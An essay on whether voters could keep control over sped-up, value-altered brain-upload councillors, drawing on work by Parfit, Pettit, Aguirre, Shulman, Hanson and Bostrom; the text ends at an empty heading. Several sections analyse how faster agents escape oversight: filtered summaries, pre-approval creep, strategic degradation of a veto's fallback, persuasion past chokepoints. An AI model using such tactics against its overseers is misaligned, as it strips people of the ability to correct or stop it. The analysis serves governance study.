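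Yudkowsky's cautions may be more useful to the council than the ideal itself. Suppose our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. By this reasoning, voters might let a heavily altered councillor stop a plan for reasons they can't follow, but not start one. Stopping and starting can't always be separated, though, since blocking the shutdown of an AI system keeps the system running. Yudkowsky also warns against humans who claim to know what other people would want on reflection. If Fred has heard a politician's argument and still disagrees, the politician can't claim to be carrying out Fred's wishes.

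### Growing up, education and conversion

Growing up would fail a strict test of consent, because no child agrees to become an adult, and most five-year-olds would be dismayed by what interests their parents. We accept the change partly because a small child has few settled values for it to override. The councillor already had settled values, and people voted for her because of them.

Education is a closer comparison. A student can't fully know beforehand what they will come to love about music or physics, and a good teacher may change what they want from life. But a good education leaves students able to argue against it, and some of them do. Voters could look for similar dissent in the council. If every councillor agreed with the engineers after being altered by them, that would look more like indoctrination.

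Some people change their values suddenly and permanently. According to the Book of Acts, Saul of Tarsus was persecuting Christians when he saw a light and heard a voice on the road to Damascus. Within days he was preaching the faith he had tried to destroy. If the experience bypassed his reason, Mele's condition might imply that he didn't preach those first sermons freely. His old allies could say they had lost him, while Christians could say he had finally understood. People tend to call a conversion learning when they share the new belief. Voters would be tempted to judge the councillor the same way, by whether they liked the idea of machine judges.

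### Tying her own hands

The councillor could try to prevent the problem by binding her later self, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. Reath (1998), in *Normative dimensions of autonomy*, sees no conflict between autonomy and deciding, after critical reflection, to take on a binding obligation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers don't count a person as autonomous while other people severely limit her choices, even if she freely accepted those limits.

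Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit a large estate and wants to give it to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and can be cancelled only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age, he asks her to let him cancel the document. Parfit thought she could reasonably feel bound to the young man she had promised, and that the older man couldn't free her from that promise.

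The councillor could sign a similar document before her scan, barring her from introducing machine judges without the consent of an unaltered copy of herself, who would have the wife's role. But if human judges really do convict many more innocent people than machines would, keeping to the document would leave those people in prison because of a promise made before anyone knew this.

Constitutions usually deal with this by making change slow instead of impossible. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, but it allows most others with a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament. A delay gives people time to notice a bad idea, but it has to be long enough for everyone. If a council runs at 100 times human speed, a cooling-off period that lasts a year for the council would give voters less than four days.

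### Does enhancement only speed things up?

A sceptic can reply that nobody's values ever met these standards. Cyr makes this case with a story by the science fiction writer Greg Egan. Brain damage leaves a man named Mark unable to enjoy anything, so doctors give him an artificial network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. At first he likes everything. He then gets controls that let him set his own preferences, and uses them to fall in love with a woman, who eventually decides that she can't have a relationship with 4,000 dead men. Mark concludes that everyone has to build a life out of what they inherit, and that he just had to face this more directly.

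Cyr argues that nobody chose the character they started with, so if people are ever free, they must be able to act freely from a character they had no control over. In that case, a manipulated person can be free too. Frankfurt agreed, and thought it didn't matter whether a person's character came from natural forces or from a manipulator. On this view, the councillor's values would have changed anyway over a long enough life, and the engineers only sped up the change.

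The argument is convincing about freedom and blame, but voters care about whether they are getting the judgment they voted for. A rewired councillor might be fully responsible for abolishing the courts without exercising that judgment. Cyr also accepts that manipulated people have less control over what they do than others, so one can still hold that some changes are worse than others.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* answers the sceptic by requiring only that you can assess your values critically, not that you are their ultimate source. The speed at which values change can affect this ability. In ordinary life, usually only one or two values change at a time, so a person can use the rest to assess the change, and friends have time to object. If half of someone's values change in a weekend, they have little left to assess the change with.

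The sceptic is right, though, that the council shouldn't have to meet a standard of purity that no human politician has ever met.

### A combined test

None of these tests is enough alone, but each covers some of the others' failures. Taken together, they suggest that the councillor's new judgment is still her own if:

1. She freely agreed to the alterations, knew which effects nobody could predict, and set limits on how far they could go.
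2. Her values changed for reasons she could examine. If an alteration changed them directly, she found out, and had the time and the means to reverse it.
3. She accepts the change when she judges it by values that the alterations left alone.
4. The woman who stood for election would come to agree if someone explained the reasons to her and gave her time to consider them.
5. She would probably have reached the same view if she had met the evidence and arguments in a different order.

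The councillor who changed her mind because of the trial records passes, as long as she also agreed to her alterations on these terms. She cared about innocent people before any of the alterations, and her earlier self could read the same records. The councillor who stopped caring about strangers fails, because she never examined that change and her earlier self would reject it if she knew the cause.

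Other cases remain undecided. If no unaltered person can follow the councillor's reasons, she can't persuade her earlier self, whether or not she has become wiser. If the alterations have affected all her values, no unaltered value remains to judge the change by, and she is in the same position as the rewired father.

The hardest case may be one where the change works exactly as planned. With a much larger working memory, the councillor can think about 10,000 defendants at once. She notices how many of them spend months in jail waiting for a human judge, and one wrongful conviction no longer seems to outweigh all that waiting. She might be seeing the whole problem for the first time, or she might have lost the ability to care about one person as people normally do. The same change to her brain made her aware of the waiting and altered how much weight she gives it, so examining the cause of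 her new judgment won't show which has happened.

Yudkowsky advises that an AI that can't work out what people want should leave the question open and ask its programmers, or stop. The council could do the same with the courts, since the country can keep its human judges for another year. The council would have much less time if the disputed judgment were about whether to shut down an AI system that was already misbehaving.

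## Could unenhanced people keep control over enhanced ones?

Voters who conclude that a councillor's judgment is no longer her own still need a way to stop her, and most of them will have to do it with the brains they have now. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one upload would need about 20,000 chips. Running uploads of one person in a thousand from a country of 50 million would therefore take a billion chips, ten times the number forecast to exist worldwide at the end of 2027. Many people would also refuse to have their brains cut into slices, whatever the price.

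### The slow chief executive

Aguirre's slow chief executive runs 50 times slower than the rapidly growing company. The chief executive's eight-hour day is 400 hours for the staff, or fifty working days. If the staff work around the clock, they get another 800 hours before the chief executive returns the next morning.

Suppose 100 enhanced managers work 50 times as fast as their unenhanced chief executive, and each makes one decision per subjective hour that the chief executive would want to know about. In the chief executive's eight-hour day, they make 40,000 such decisions. At a minute each, the chief executive can review 480, or about 1%. Somebody has to summarise the rest, and whoever writes the summaries decides which problems the chief executive hears about.

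Approval is just as hard. A decision that takes the chief executive ten minutes keeps the staff waiting for more than eight hours. If a project needs twenty approvals in a row, the staff spend about a month of their time waiting. Rivals whose managers don't ask for approval will finish that much earlier, so the chief executive will soon hear good arguments for approving whole categories of decisions in advance.

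Mistakes also grow before anyone can correct them. If the staff start a bad project at nine in the morning and it doubles in size every ten of their working days, it will be 32 times as big by five in the afternoon. The chief executive can still cancel it, but other projects will depend on it by then, so cancelling it would do far more damage.

The hardest problem to notice is not knowing what to ask. To ask good questions, the boss needs a rough picture of how the business works, and by the end of the day that picture is ten weeks out of date. The staff can suggest questions, but then they are choosing what they get checked on. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes where this leads when the staff are AI systems. Their advice is good again and again, until the human does nothing but click "yes, go ahead". A boss who can't follow the reasoning also can't tell whether the adviser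 could have argued just as convincingly for the opposite decision.

The slow chief executive has only one day in every ten weeks to oversee the company. A board of directors that meets for one day every ten weeks gives its company no more attention, and some boards govern quite well. But directors, unlike the slow chief executive, live through the weeks between meetings, when they read the news, hear gossip about the company, and can meet the next day if something goes wrong.

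A lot depends on the size of the gap. At five times human speed, a voter's working day is one working week for the council, so the voter is like a director who comes in every Monday. At 100 times, it is twenty working weeks. Aguirre thinks even this understates the gap with superintelligence, and compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do whatever the fern wanted, the fern wouldn't control anything. The comparison is unfair to voters who face a faithful upload, because she can explain herself in ordinary language, though it may be fair after she has been altered a hundred times.

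### Why waiting hurts fast minds more

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that slow institutions hold back fast minds more than slow minds. Suppose a permit takes 30 days, and applicants can keep improving their design while they wait. The permit doesn't delay a team that needs 100 days to find a good design, but it delays a team that needs one day by 29 days. The paper concludes that the immediate danger comes from how much critical infrastructure an AI controls, not from how intelligent it is. Even an AI that could talk people into handing over control would have to get through institutional and technical chokepoints.

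The argument also applies to uploads, and it is the best reason to think voters could manage a council much faster than they are. An official's slowness is not a handicap if nothing can happen until the official signs.

But if the council thinks at 100 times human speed, a 30-day wait gives it the equivalent of more than eight years to look for a way around the official or work out how to persuade them. Chokepoints therefore work best when they are physical. If a circuit breaker can only be closed by hand, by two people in the same room, the extra thinking time won't make the breaker easier to close, though it may help the council persuade the two people.

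### Hiring someone cleverer than you

Economists call this a principal–agent problem. A principal, such as a patient or a shareholder, needs an agent who knows more about the work. Before hiring, the principal can't easily tell good agents from bad ones, and afterwards can't see everything the agent does.

*High level hopes for AI alignment* retells an extreme version of this problem by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old with no trusted adult inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire someone to run it and act as a parent. The voters are better off than this child in one way, because they chose the councillors before the enhancement, when the candidates were about as clever as they were. But the usual ways of keeping an agent honest once chosen get weaker as the agent gets faster.

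Consider the fear of losing the next election. Suppose a councillor cares 3% less about an event for each subjective year she has to wait for it. If the next election is four years away and her speed-up factor is S, the fraction of its full weight that it has in her decisions today is

0.97^(4S)

For an ordinary politician, this is 0.89. At five times human speed it is 0.54, and at 100 times it is about 0.000005, so the election hardly matters to her. A councillor who expects to live for thousands of years might be far more patient than this. If she isn't, then at 100 times human speed voters would have to hold an election every two weeks to give her the incentives of an ordinary four-year term. A randomly chosen panel of citizens with the power to recall her could provide those incentives without asking the whole country to vote 25 times a year.

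Enhancement does less to weaken random audits. If unenhanced auditors check a random 1% of an enhanced councillor's decisions and she makes 1,000 corrupt ones, the chance that they miss them all is about one in 23,000. They can check months later and at their own pace. But a single decisive act has a 99% chance of going unchecked, and audits are useless if the auditors can't recognise corruption when they see it.

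### What a human past changes

A councillor who began as a human wants the respect of people she knows. She may have a brother among the voters, and she knows what it is like to queue at a government office. Prizes, shame and the threat of prison influence people because they have motives like these, and nobody knows whether an AI would have them.

Human motives include ambition and spite, though, and according to the memo it is far from obvious that emulations would be more trustworthy than AI. Carlsmith says in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that we should be extremely careful about creating any agents much more intelligent than ourselves, including new biological ones, human or not. Chimpanzees would have been wise to think hard before building humans. Carlsmith also explains that large organisations are less alarming than they might be because, however large, they consist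 of people, so human abilities limit what they can do and human values guide them to some extent. Enhancement removes the limit on ability at once, and may weaken the influence of human values over time.

The councillors' self-interest could help the voters. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) presents an economic model in which an AI that wants paperclips wouldn't switch on a stronger AI that wants only power, because it couldn't control the stronger AI, which would take all its resources. By the same logic, eleven councillors should want to stop the twelfth from becoming much more capable than they are, even if they care nothing for the voters. The logic fails for a councillor who expects to *become* the stronger mind, since she thinks of its power as hers.

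### Courts, ministers and trustees

People already govern others who know more than they do. In English medical negligence cases, a doctor is usually not liable if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did. Since a House of Lords decision in 1997, judges can reject that opinion if it isn't logically defensible. Judges without medical training can do this because the patient's lawyers also hire medical experts, who point out its weaknesses.

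Ministers are in a worse position. The sociologist Max Weber observed about a century ago that a politician faces trained officials as an amateur faces experts. Ministers get by with outside advisers, with rivalry between departments, and by judging officials on results. None of this makes them experts, and some never get much control.

Trust law offers a different method, for people who can't supervise at all. In *Keech v Sandford*, an English case of 1726, a trustee held the lease of a market on behalf of a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it himself. The court made him give it up, though nobody had proved that he did anything wrong. A child can't check how hard a trustee tried to get the renewal, so the court barred trustees from taking such leases for themselves. Similarly, voters can't judge whether a councillor has good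 reasons for buying a chip factory, but they could forbid councillors to own chip factories, and ordinary inspectors can find out who owns one.

Surgeons, officials and trustees think at the same speed as the people who judge them. People who judge experts well also tend to have experts of their own. Voters would probably need some enhanced people working for them against the council.

### Who goes first

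The first people with enhanced minds would have an early advantage in deciding who was enhanced next. Wiley reports that at the Carboncopies workshop, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether a few wise people or the public as a whole should oversee the world's AI systems. Goertzel preferred the public, and pointed out that the present arrangement has the disadvantages of a small group without the wisdom, because the people in charge are whichever corporate and military leaders seized control. Wiley doubts that crowds are any better, since they turn into mobs, and asks whether minorities would want the majority to direct the world's AI.

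At current prices, running one upload would cost about $350 million a year, so without a public rule, governments, armies or very rich companies would choose the first people to be uploaded. A lottery among volunteers would be fairer, but people who volunteer for a procedure that may kill them, in return for enormous power, wouldn't be typical citizens.

### Votes for copies

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider what happens to democracy when some citizens can copy themselves. Software can be copied quickly, so digital minds could outnumber biological humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. If each had a vote, they would legally control taxes, benefits and property law.

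Basic income raises the same difficulty. If every mind gets an equal payment, the payment shrinks as the population grows, until a human can't live on it. If the government gives money to whoever benefits most from it, the money that keeps a human alive for a day might go to a digital mind that can live on it for a year. Uploads are nowhere near this point, because an upload that costs $350 million a year would have to become about 17,500 times cheaper just to match a person who lives on $20,000 a year.

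Shulman and Bostrom test possible rules by asking whether we would accept them for humans in a similar position. If people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit how often they did it, or require parents to set aside money for the child's support first. And if people could copy themselves, we wouldn't let the richest candidate win an election by making the most copies. One solution is for people who copy themselves to share their vote with the copies. A person with 99 copies would then have a hundredth of a vote, as would each copy.

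Dividing one vote among a person and her copies removes the incentive to copy yourself for votes. But if she had 99 copies, one who had lived apart for thirty years, with her own friends and opinions, would still have only a hundredth of a vote. A thief who ran 99 copies of someone would also reduce that person's vote by 99%, unless the law counted only copies the original had agreed to.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much someone gains from a longer life. A councillor running at 100 times human speed might conclude that she should have 100 votes, since she lives under each law for 100 times as many subjective years. But people who sleep less also spend more waking time under each law, and we don't give them extra votes.

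*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the argument conflates two kinds of claim. A million digital minds may outweigh one human by their number, but it isn't clear that anyone should give way to a single mind because it gets a million times as much happiness from the same resources. The difference matters for voting, which normally counts people regardless of how much each stands to gain.

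Even counting people may become difficult. Bostrom and Shulman accept in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that present human norms won't always suit minds so unlike ours. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that they don't go nearly far enough, and compares their list to an update of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by people who haven't noticed that its basic concepts will stop making sense. If a councillor can run forty copies for an hour and then keep one, an election official can't work out from "one person, one vote" how many votes to allow.

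Shulman and Bostrom describe a bargain that both sides might accept. If digital minds make the world vastly richer, humans could have wonderful lives on 0.01% of its resources, while digital minds got the other 99.99%. Each side would get nearly everything it could want, but the humans would depend on the much stronger side to keep its promise.

### Retired humans beside a fast economy

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes in detail how humans might live under something like this bargain. Hanson calls brain emulations "ems", as Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* explains. In the book, most ems are copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. They typically run at about 1,000 times human speed, live in hot, crowded cities of computers, and do nearly all the work. The economy doubles every month or so.

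No human can compete for jobs in such an economy, because employers can copy a good worker until wages fall to about the cost of the hardware. Humans therefore live on what they own. An economy that doubles every month grows by a factor of 4,096 in a year. Someone who invested $10,000 at the start of the year and kept pace with that growth would end it with about $41 million. Someone who invested a month later would have half as much, and someone with no savings, insurance or generous relatives could starve even as the economy grew.

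Hanson thinks ems would mostly leave human property alone because they would rely on the same laws and contracts that protect it to keep the peace among themselves. Taking everything from humans would make every em's property less safe. Similarly, most pensioners no longer work, but hardly anyone proposes to seize their savings.

This is a reasonable argument for the short run, but a short time for humans is a very long time for ems. Hanson expects the whole era to last a year or two by the calendar, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years. For a human to keep their property for two years, property law would have to last longer, in em time, than almost any legal system in history.

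Even if it did, the humans in Hanson's scenario wouldn't be in control. Pensioners today can vote, and politicians are afraid of them. Hanson's humans are more like people with a good pension from a foreign country, who have to hope that the foreigners keep paying.

### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has spent much of his career on what is wrong with a position like theirs. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues against the common view that you are free as long as nobody interferes with you. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master lets him. If the master's mood changed, nothing would protect the slave, so he has to watch that mood and keep the master pleased.

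Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere with you at will. You can be free in this sense even when someone does interfere with you. For example, a tax you dislike needn't make you unfree if you and other citizens have a real share in controlling the government that collects it. Pettit later suggested a simple test of a free society, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery.

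By Pettit's standard, a council that could ignore its voters at any time makes them unfree, even if it is benevolent. This objection is stronger than the usual worry that the councillors' values might drift, because it applies even if those values stay the same.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that the likelihood of interference is what matters. A large enough group of neighbours could overpower almost anyone, yet we don't usually feel enslaved by our neighbours. If the master is certain to stay kind, the slave's remaining complaint seems rather abstract.

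The reply works where people can estimate the likelihood, as they roughly can for neighbours forming gangs. But nobody knows how often a council of altered uploads would turn on its voters, and the voters couldn't check the council's own estimate, so it is safer to ask what the council *could* do. That is also easier to find out.

### Stolen people

The council may not be the only group with access to enhanced minds. IEET's *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* points out that anyone who gets into the computer holding an upload can copy it without limit. The closest comparison is money in a bank account, which is also data that we trust an institution to guard and that thieves sometimes steal.

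A foreign government would gain much more from stealing an uploaded councillor than from stealing money. It could question a thousand copies of her about the country's defences. It could also try ten thousand arguments on the copies until one changed her mind about a treaty, then use that argument on the real councillor at the next summit, where she would think she had been persuaded in an ordinary negotiation.

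In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the dangers of emulation depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Uploads need computing time to exist and to work. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect that computing time. But if it is easy to steal, a country could gain a workforce or an army by breaking into someone else's data centre, and its rivals would have reason to attack first. That would make emulation much more likely to destabilise relations between states.

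The order of discoveries matters too. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that emulation is safer if it comes sooner, while computers are slow, because its effects will be more gradual. With less confidence, they suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more people would then be among the first emulations. Both are ways to keep voters from suddenly coming under the control of a few very fast emulations.

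Eckersley and Sandberg also tentatively recommend open science and free software. They argue that if computers can be made secure, publishing the methods and the software makes emulation safer, presumably because no single group can get far ahead in secret and outsiders can look for flaws. If computers are hopelessly insecure, openness may be more dangerous, but they lean towards thinking computers can be secured. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* gives a reason to disagree even if every computer is secure, because AI developers can read open research on half-finished emulations as easily as anyone else.

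An IEET article proposes that an upload have strong encryption, a way to find out where it is, and a function that erases it if someone steals it. Erasure would kill the uploaded person whenever a computer decided that they had been kidnapped, so a safeguard that sounds sensible for a laptop is much harder to justify here.

### A switch on a person

The voters could try to escape domination by keeping a switch that stops the council. But if the councillors are persons, the voters dominate them by holding the switch, even if they never use it.

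Bradley and Saad illustrate how badly this could go with the story of Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe, the company monitors her thoughts, confines her, and stages false escapes to see what she will do. When she chooses wrongly, engineers erase her memory, adjust her brain and try again. They also give her an aversion to thinking about her own values. She has no vote and no property. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in her treatment, and nervous voters might demand nearly all of them.

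Bradley and Saad argue that people's right to protect themselves doesn't justify killing Emma, because she hasn't attacked anyone. Killing her for what she might do, they say, is like assassinating innocent scientists because their knowledge is dangerous. Her makers also created the danger themselves. The councillors have a weaker complaint than Emma, since they ran for office and could agree to a switch before the scan.

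Shulman and Bostrom consider whether we could instead create digital minds that sincerely want to protect humans, in large enough numbers to outvote the rest. They think the result might be morally acceptable, but they are less sure about the method. Few people object when parents teach children to respect their elders, but many more would object if parents edited a child's genes to guarantee that respect.

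Whoever controls an upload's virtual environment has further power over her, beyond what a jailer has over a prisoner. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* notes that digital people would experience whatever world the controller chose, and that without human rights they could face a frightening degree of control.

Pettit's theory suggests a way to reduce the conflict, because it objects only to power that people can use at will. The rules could allow voters to use a switch only after a court confirms that certain conditions are met, and could require a time limit, a public explanation and a right of appeal. The switch could also pause a councillor without erasing her. If the voters paused her for 48 hours, no time would pass from her point of view, and she would lose none of her life. But colleagues running at 100 times human speed would experience 200 days in which they could make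 decisions without her, so a pause is more like a suspension from office than a prison sentence. Most democracies already have ways to suspend officials, and few people think this enslaves them.

### Arrangements that might satisfy both sides

Broad access to enhancement would shrink the gap between enhanced and unenhanced people. If everyone who wanted an upload could have one, far more people would be able to watch the council. Uploads currently cost too much for that, and people who refused them would still need protection. Cheap enhancement would also bring competition and selection among copies, which could take control away from both groups.

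Limiting the speed of uploads is less drastic than editing their values, and treats them with more respect. Aguirre proposes a legal cap on the computing power that an AI system may use while it runs, partly to stop it from operating too fast. The cap would be enforced by mechanisms built into the chips. Since only a few companies make such chips, governments could plausibly enforce it, and the same cap could apply to uploads. But the country sped up its councillors so that they could keep pace with AI. If the cap applied only to the council, they would fall behind again, and if it applied to everybody, there would be much less reason to have the council.

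A better version lets the councillors think as fast as they like and delays only their actions. For example, their orders might take effect after 30 days unless an unenhanced court agreed that there was an emergency. The court would have to be strict, since the council could keep claiming emergencies to avoid the delay.

Voters could also keep a veto over a short list of basic matters, such as elections, further alterations, and who owns the power stations and chip factories. They wouldn't need to understand a proposal to refuse it. But the veto's value depends on what happens after a refusal. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 that the worse the result of a refusal is for voters, the more the proposer can get them to accept. Suppose voters want the council to run 30% of the power grid, and dislike too much as strongly as too little. If a refusal leaves the council with 25%,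 it can get them to accept anything up to just under 35%. If a refusal leaves it with only 10%, and the rest of the grid badly short of operators, it can get nearly 50%. A council that wanted more power could therefore let the alternative decay for a few years before calling the vote. To keep their veto effective, voters would have to keep paying for engineers and power stations they might never need.

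In a mixed system, enhanced councillors might draft laws for an unenhanced chamber to accept or reject. The chamber would employ a few enhanced advocates of its own to find whatever the council had left out. This copies what courts do with expert witnesses, and it doesn't require either group to own the other. The system would fail if the advocates came to feel closer to the council than to the people who paid them, which seems quite likely if the council members are the only people they can really talk to.

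Adding intermediate levels might help with that, since each person would deal only with somebody slightly faster. In Aguirre's story about such a chain, a fern charms a six-year-old, who writes instructions for a seven-year-old, and so on up to the head of General Motors. The company ends up serving the fern only as far as the people at the top happen to care about children and ferns. A chain of councillors would have the same weakness, but with the advantage that everyone at the top would remember having been at the bottom.

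Civilian control of armies is probably the nearest thing to a working precedent. Soldiers could overthrow almost any government, and in many countries they haven't tried for generations. One reason is that a coup needs many officers to move together, and the plotters have to approach people who may report them. Another is that soldiers have parents and children among the civilians. Twelve councillors running at 100 times human speed could hold a ten-hour meeting in six minutes, so voters would lose most of the protection that comes from slow plotting. Divided loyalties would still protect the voters, as long as the councillors kept such loyalties after being altered.

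## Would copying and competition take control away from everyone?

Suppose the safeguards work, so the twelve councillors keep the values they campaigned on and respect the voters' veto. Computers get much cheaper, and the country lets other people upload and copy themselves, taking the same care over every copy. Even if no upload's values change, the values of the population can still change, because some uploads make more copies of themselves than others do.

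### A one per cent advantage

Say the country starts with 100,000 uploads, and 100 of them never take an evening off. They spend the extra earnings on hardware for copies, so in each cycle of copying their numbers grow 1% faster than everyone else's. If they start as a share p of the population, the odds that a randomly chosen upload is one of them after n cycles are

p/(1 − p) × 1.01ⁿ

| Cycles | Share who never take an evening off |
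|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 13% |
| 750 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

Over 1,000 cycles, the odds grow by a factor of about 21,000. If each cycle takes a week, this takes 19 years. It happens without anyone seizing power or changing their mind, and hardly anyone would notice it for nearly five years.

The same arithmetic applies to biological humans, but a thousand human generations take about 25,000 years, and children often reject their parents' values. Success at work doesn't reliably lead to more children, either. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, point out that a top lawyer may have none while someone on the minimum wage has three. An upload can spend its wages on copies of itself, or an employer might pay for them, and the copies start out with all its values. If the best worker in a field were a tenth of a per cent better than the second best, every employer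 might choose to run copies of the best, which in a large profession could then outnumber the second best by millions to one.

Uploads who value their free evenings could respond by working just as hard. Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* discusses the idea that good values are no handicap in a contest like this, because people who hold them can adopt whatever strategy is winning. Someone who wants people to be happy can compete with a machine whose goal is to make paperclips by gathering resources in the same way and using them differently at the end. This works for values that can wait, but not for evenings off, because an upload who works every evening to keep up has lost them anyway.

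### Copies that would die for one another

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour superorganisms, which are groups of copied minds that act as one agent and will sacrifice members for the group.

The argument assumes that copying an upload costs little. A person's output varies a lot over a day, because people get tired, bored and distracted. A firm could save an upload's state during her best hour and start a fresh copy from it for every short task. When the copy finished, the firm would delete it and reuse the hardware for the next one. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times for work that takes less than about an hour.

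Most people would object to being the copy that gets deleted, but some might not. Someone who agrees with Parfit that identity isn't what matters could see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. A soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies carried on her life. Even a selfish founder has a reason to make her copies loyal to one another. If she cares equally about two future copies of herself, she will get more of what she wants if each copy cares about the other as much as itself.

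Willingness to be deleted also makes the copies easier to trust. The group can put thousands of copies of a member through staged temptations, pick a saved state whose copies pass, and delete each working copy before experience changes its loyalties. It can also try huge numbers of teaching methods and brain alterations, keep the best result and delete the failures. Uploads who wanted to go on living would resist all this. A loyal group could also keep its improved members' wages high by limiting their number, and it wouldn't need patents or police to stop them from copying themselves.

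These advantages matter most once copying has driven wages down to the cost of the hardware, as in *The Age of Em*. Then even a slightly more productive group can outbid everyone else for computers, and uploads who insist on staying alive can't afford the hardware they run on. A government could ban such groups, but Shulman expects countries that allowed them to grow much faster, which would pressure the others to follow.

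Shulman gives the example of a war between two powers in which whoever strikes first will destroy the other but lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would see this as a terrible risk. A superorganism would see the losses as no worse than the deletions it carries out on a normal day, because it could replace its dead on captured hardware.

A government could use the same loyalty to staff an inspectorate with copies of one carefully tested person, resetting them before their goals drifted. With enough copies, it could assign an inspector to every resident. Shulman notes that this could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or protect a liberal constitution, but could equally maintain a permanent totalitarian state. This would be a very odd kind of human control, because the goals one person had on one day would direct billions of later minds, each of which would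 be reset before it could reconsider them.

### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson disagrees in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He says successful systems in nature and business share values closely on a small scale and much less on a large one. The parts of one brain share more than the members of a species do, and a team shares more than a nation. Keeping values the same across a large system is hard, because its parts adapt to different circumstances, and finding and correcting the resulting differences takes a lot of effort. A mind's values may not sit in a small separate file that someone can copy into every part. The benefits of shared values are also uncertain, since people who want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly. Even if uploads made values easier to share, Hanson would expect somewhat larger organisations, not one that covers the world.

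Hanson also thinks that running only brief copies of a single mind would be bad for innovation. Copies that spend years on different jobs get better at them, but it may be impossible to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps resetting to one version therefore gets a worker who is fairly good at everything but worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution and culture have already adapted people to working in loyal teams, so using tests to push loyalty much further would probably make them less mentally agile.

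Finally, Hanson says that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains Shulman describes. Before being copied, an upload could agree that the copy would start life with certain resources and end it when it could no longer pay. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough, and they didn't need to share values with the farmers who replaced them. Uploads would already need property rights to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, and applying those rights among copies of one person would take little extra effort. Hanson accepts, though, that workers copied from the same highly trained upload would find it a bit easier to cooperate.

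Hanson is probably right about scale, because Shulman never shows why the advantages of a loyal group should keep growing until it includes everybody. The point about innovation looks weaker than it once did, because OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents ran on the same model but still pooled different ideas in writing. A superorganism could likewise pool anything its members can write down, though not skills that take years of practice.

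Contracts also replace loyalty less completely than Hanson suggests. A copy that agreed to die when its money ran out may change its mind when that day comes, and then somebody has to switch it off by force. Shulman's superorganisms avoid that problem. Hanson expects some selection for uploads who accept such deals peacefully, though less than a superorganism would need. So in both futures competition favours minds that accept deletion more readily than most of us would. Shulman's future has a founder whose goals direct these minds, and Hanson's has no one in that role.

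### Losing consciousness, or just the fun

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways competition among uploads could destroy what people value, but does not predict that either will happen.

In the first scenario, uploads find that they can hire parts of minds more cheaply than they can run their own. An upload drops her arithmetic and buys it from a specialist supplier, then rents a language module for anything she has to write. Eventually a certified "executive module" takes her goals as input and makes her decisions. Uploads who still do everything for themselves have higher expenses, so their share of the population shrinks. The economy might end up enormously rich and full of structures more intelligent than any human, but with nobody conscious to enjoy the wealth.

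This depends on how well minds can be split into separate modules. Bostrom admits that a language module might have to fit a particular mathematics module so closely that whole, human-sized minds would remain the most efficient. But human minds may be the best design only for brains that are made of slow neurons and can't exchange parts.

In the second scenario, uploads stay conscious but give up everything they enjoy. Humour, love, games, music and friendship were useful to our ancestors, or at least didn't hold them back. These may not help an upload compete for work. The uploads who spread fastest might be those content with endless drudgery.

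Bostrom doubts that any of these pleasures would last as ways of showing off. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to grow it, and a good joke may similarly show a person's intelligence. But uploads that copy themselves don't need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly, much as a bank asks for account statements instead of looking at a customer's watch.

*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) makes the better objection that human values themselves came from harsh competition. If evolution produced creatures who love their friends, competition can't always be hostile to such values. That is true, but evolution also produced creatures without those values, such as tapeworms. Bostrom adds that our own history is a biased sample, because anyone able to wonder about this would live on a planet where evolution had led to minds like ours,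 even if it almost never does.

People who kept their pleasures might not die out. If property rights held, they could live comfortably forever while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards nothing. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the resources that went to joyless competitors could have supported good lives. The survivors would also have almost no influence over anything outside their own property.

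### Minds that merge

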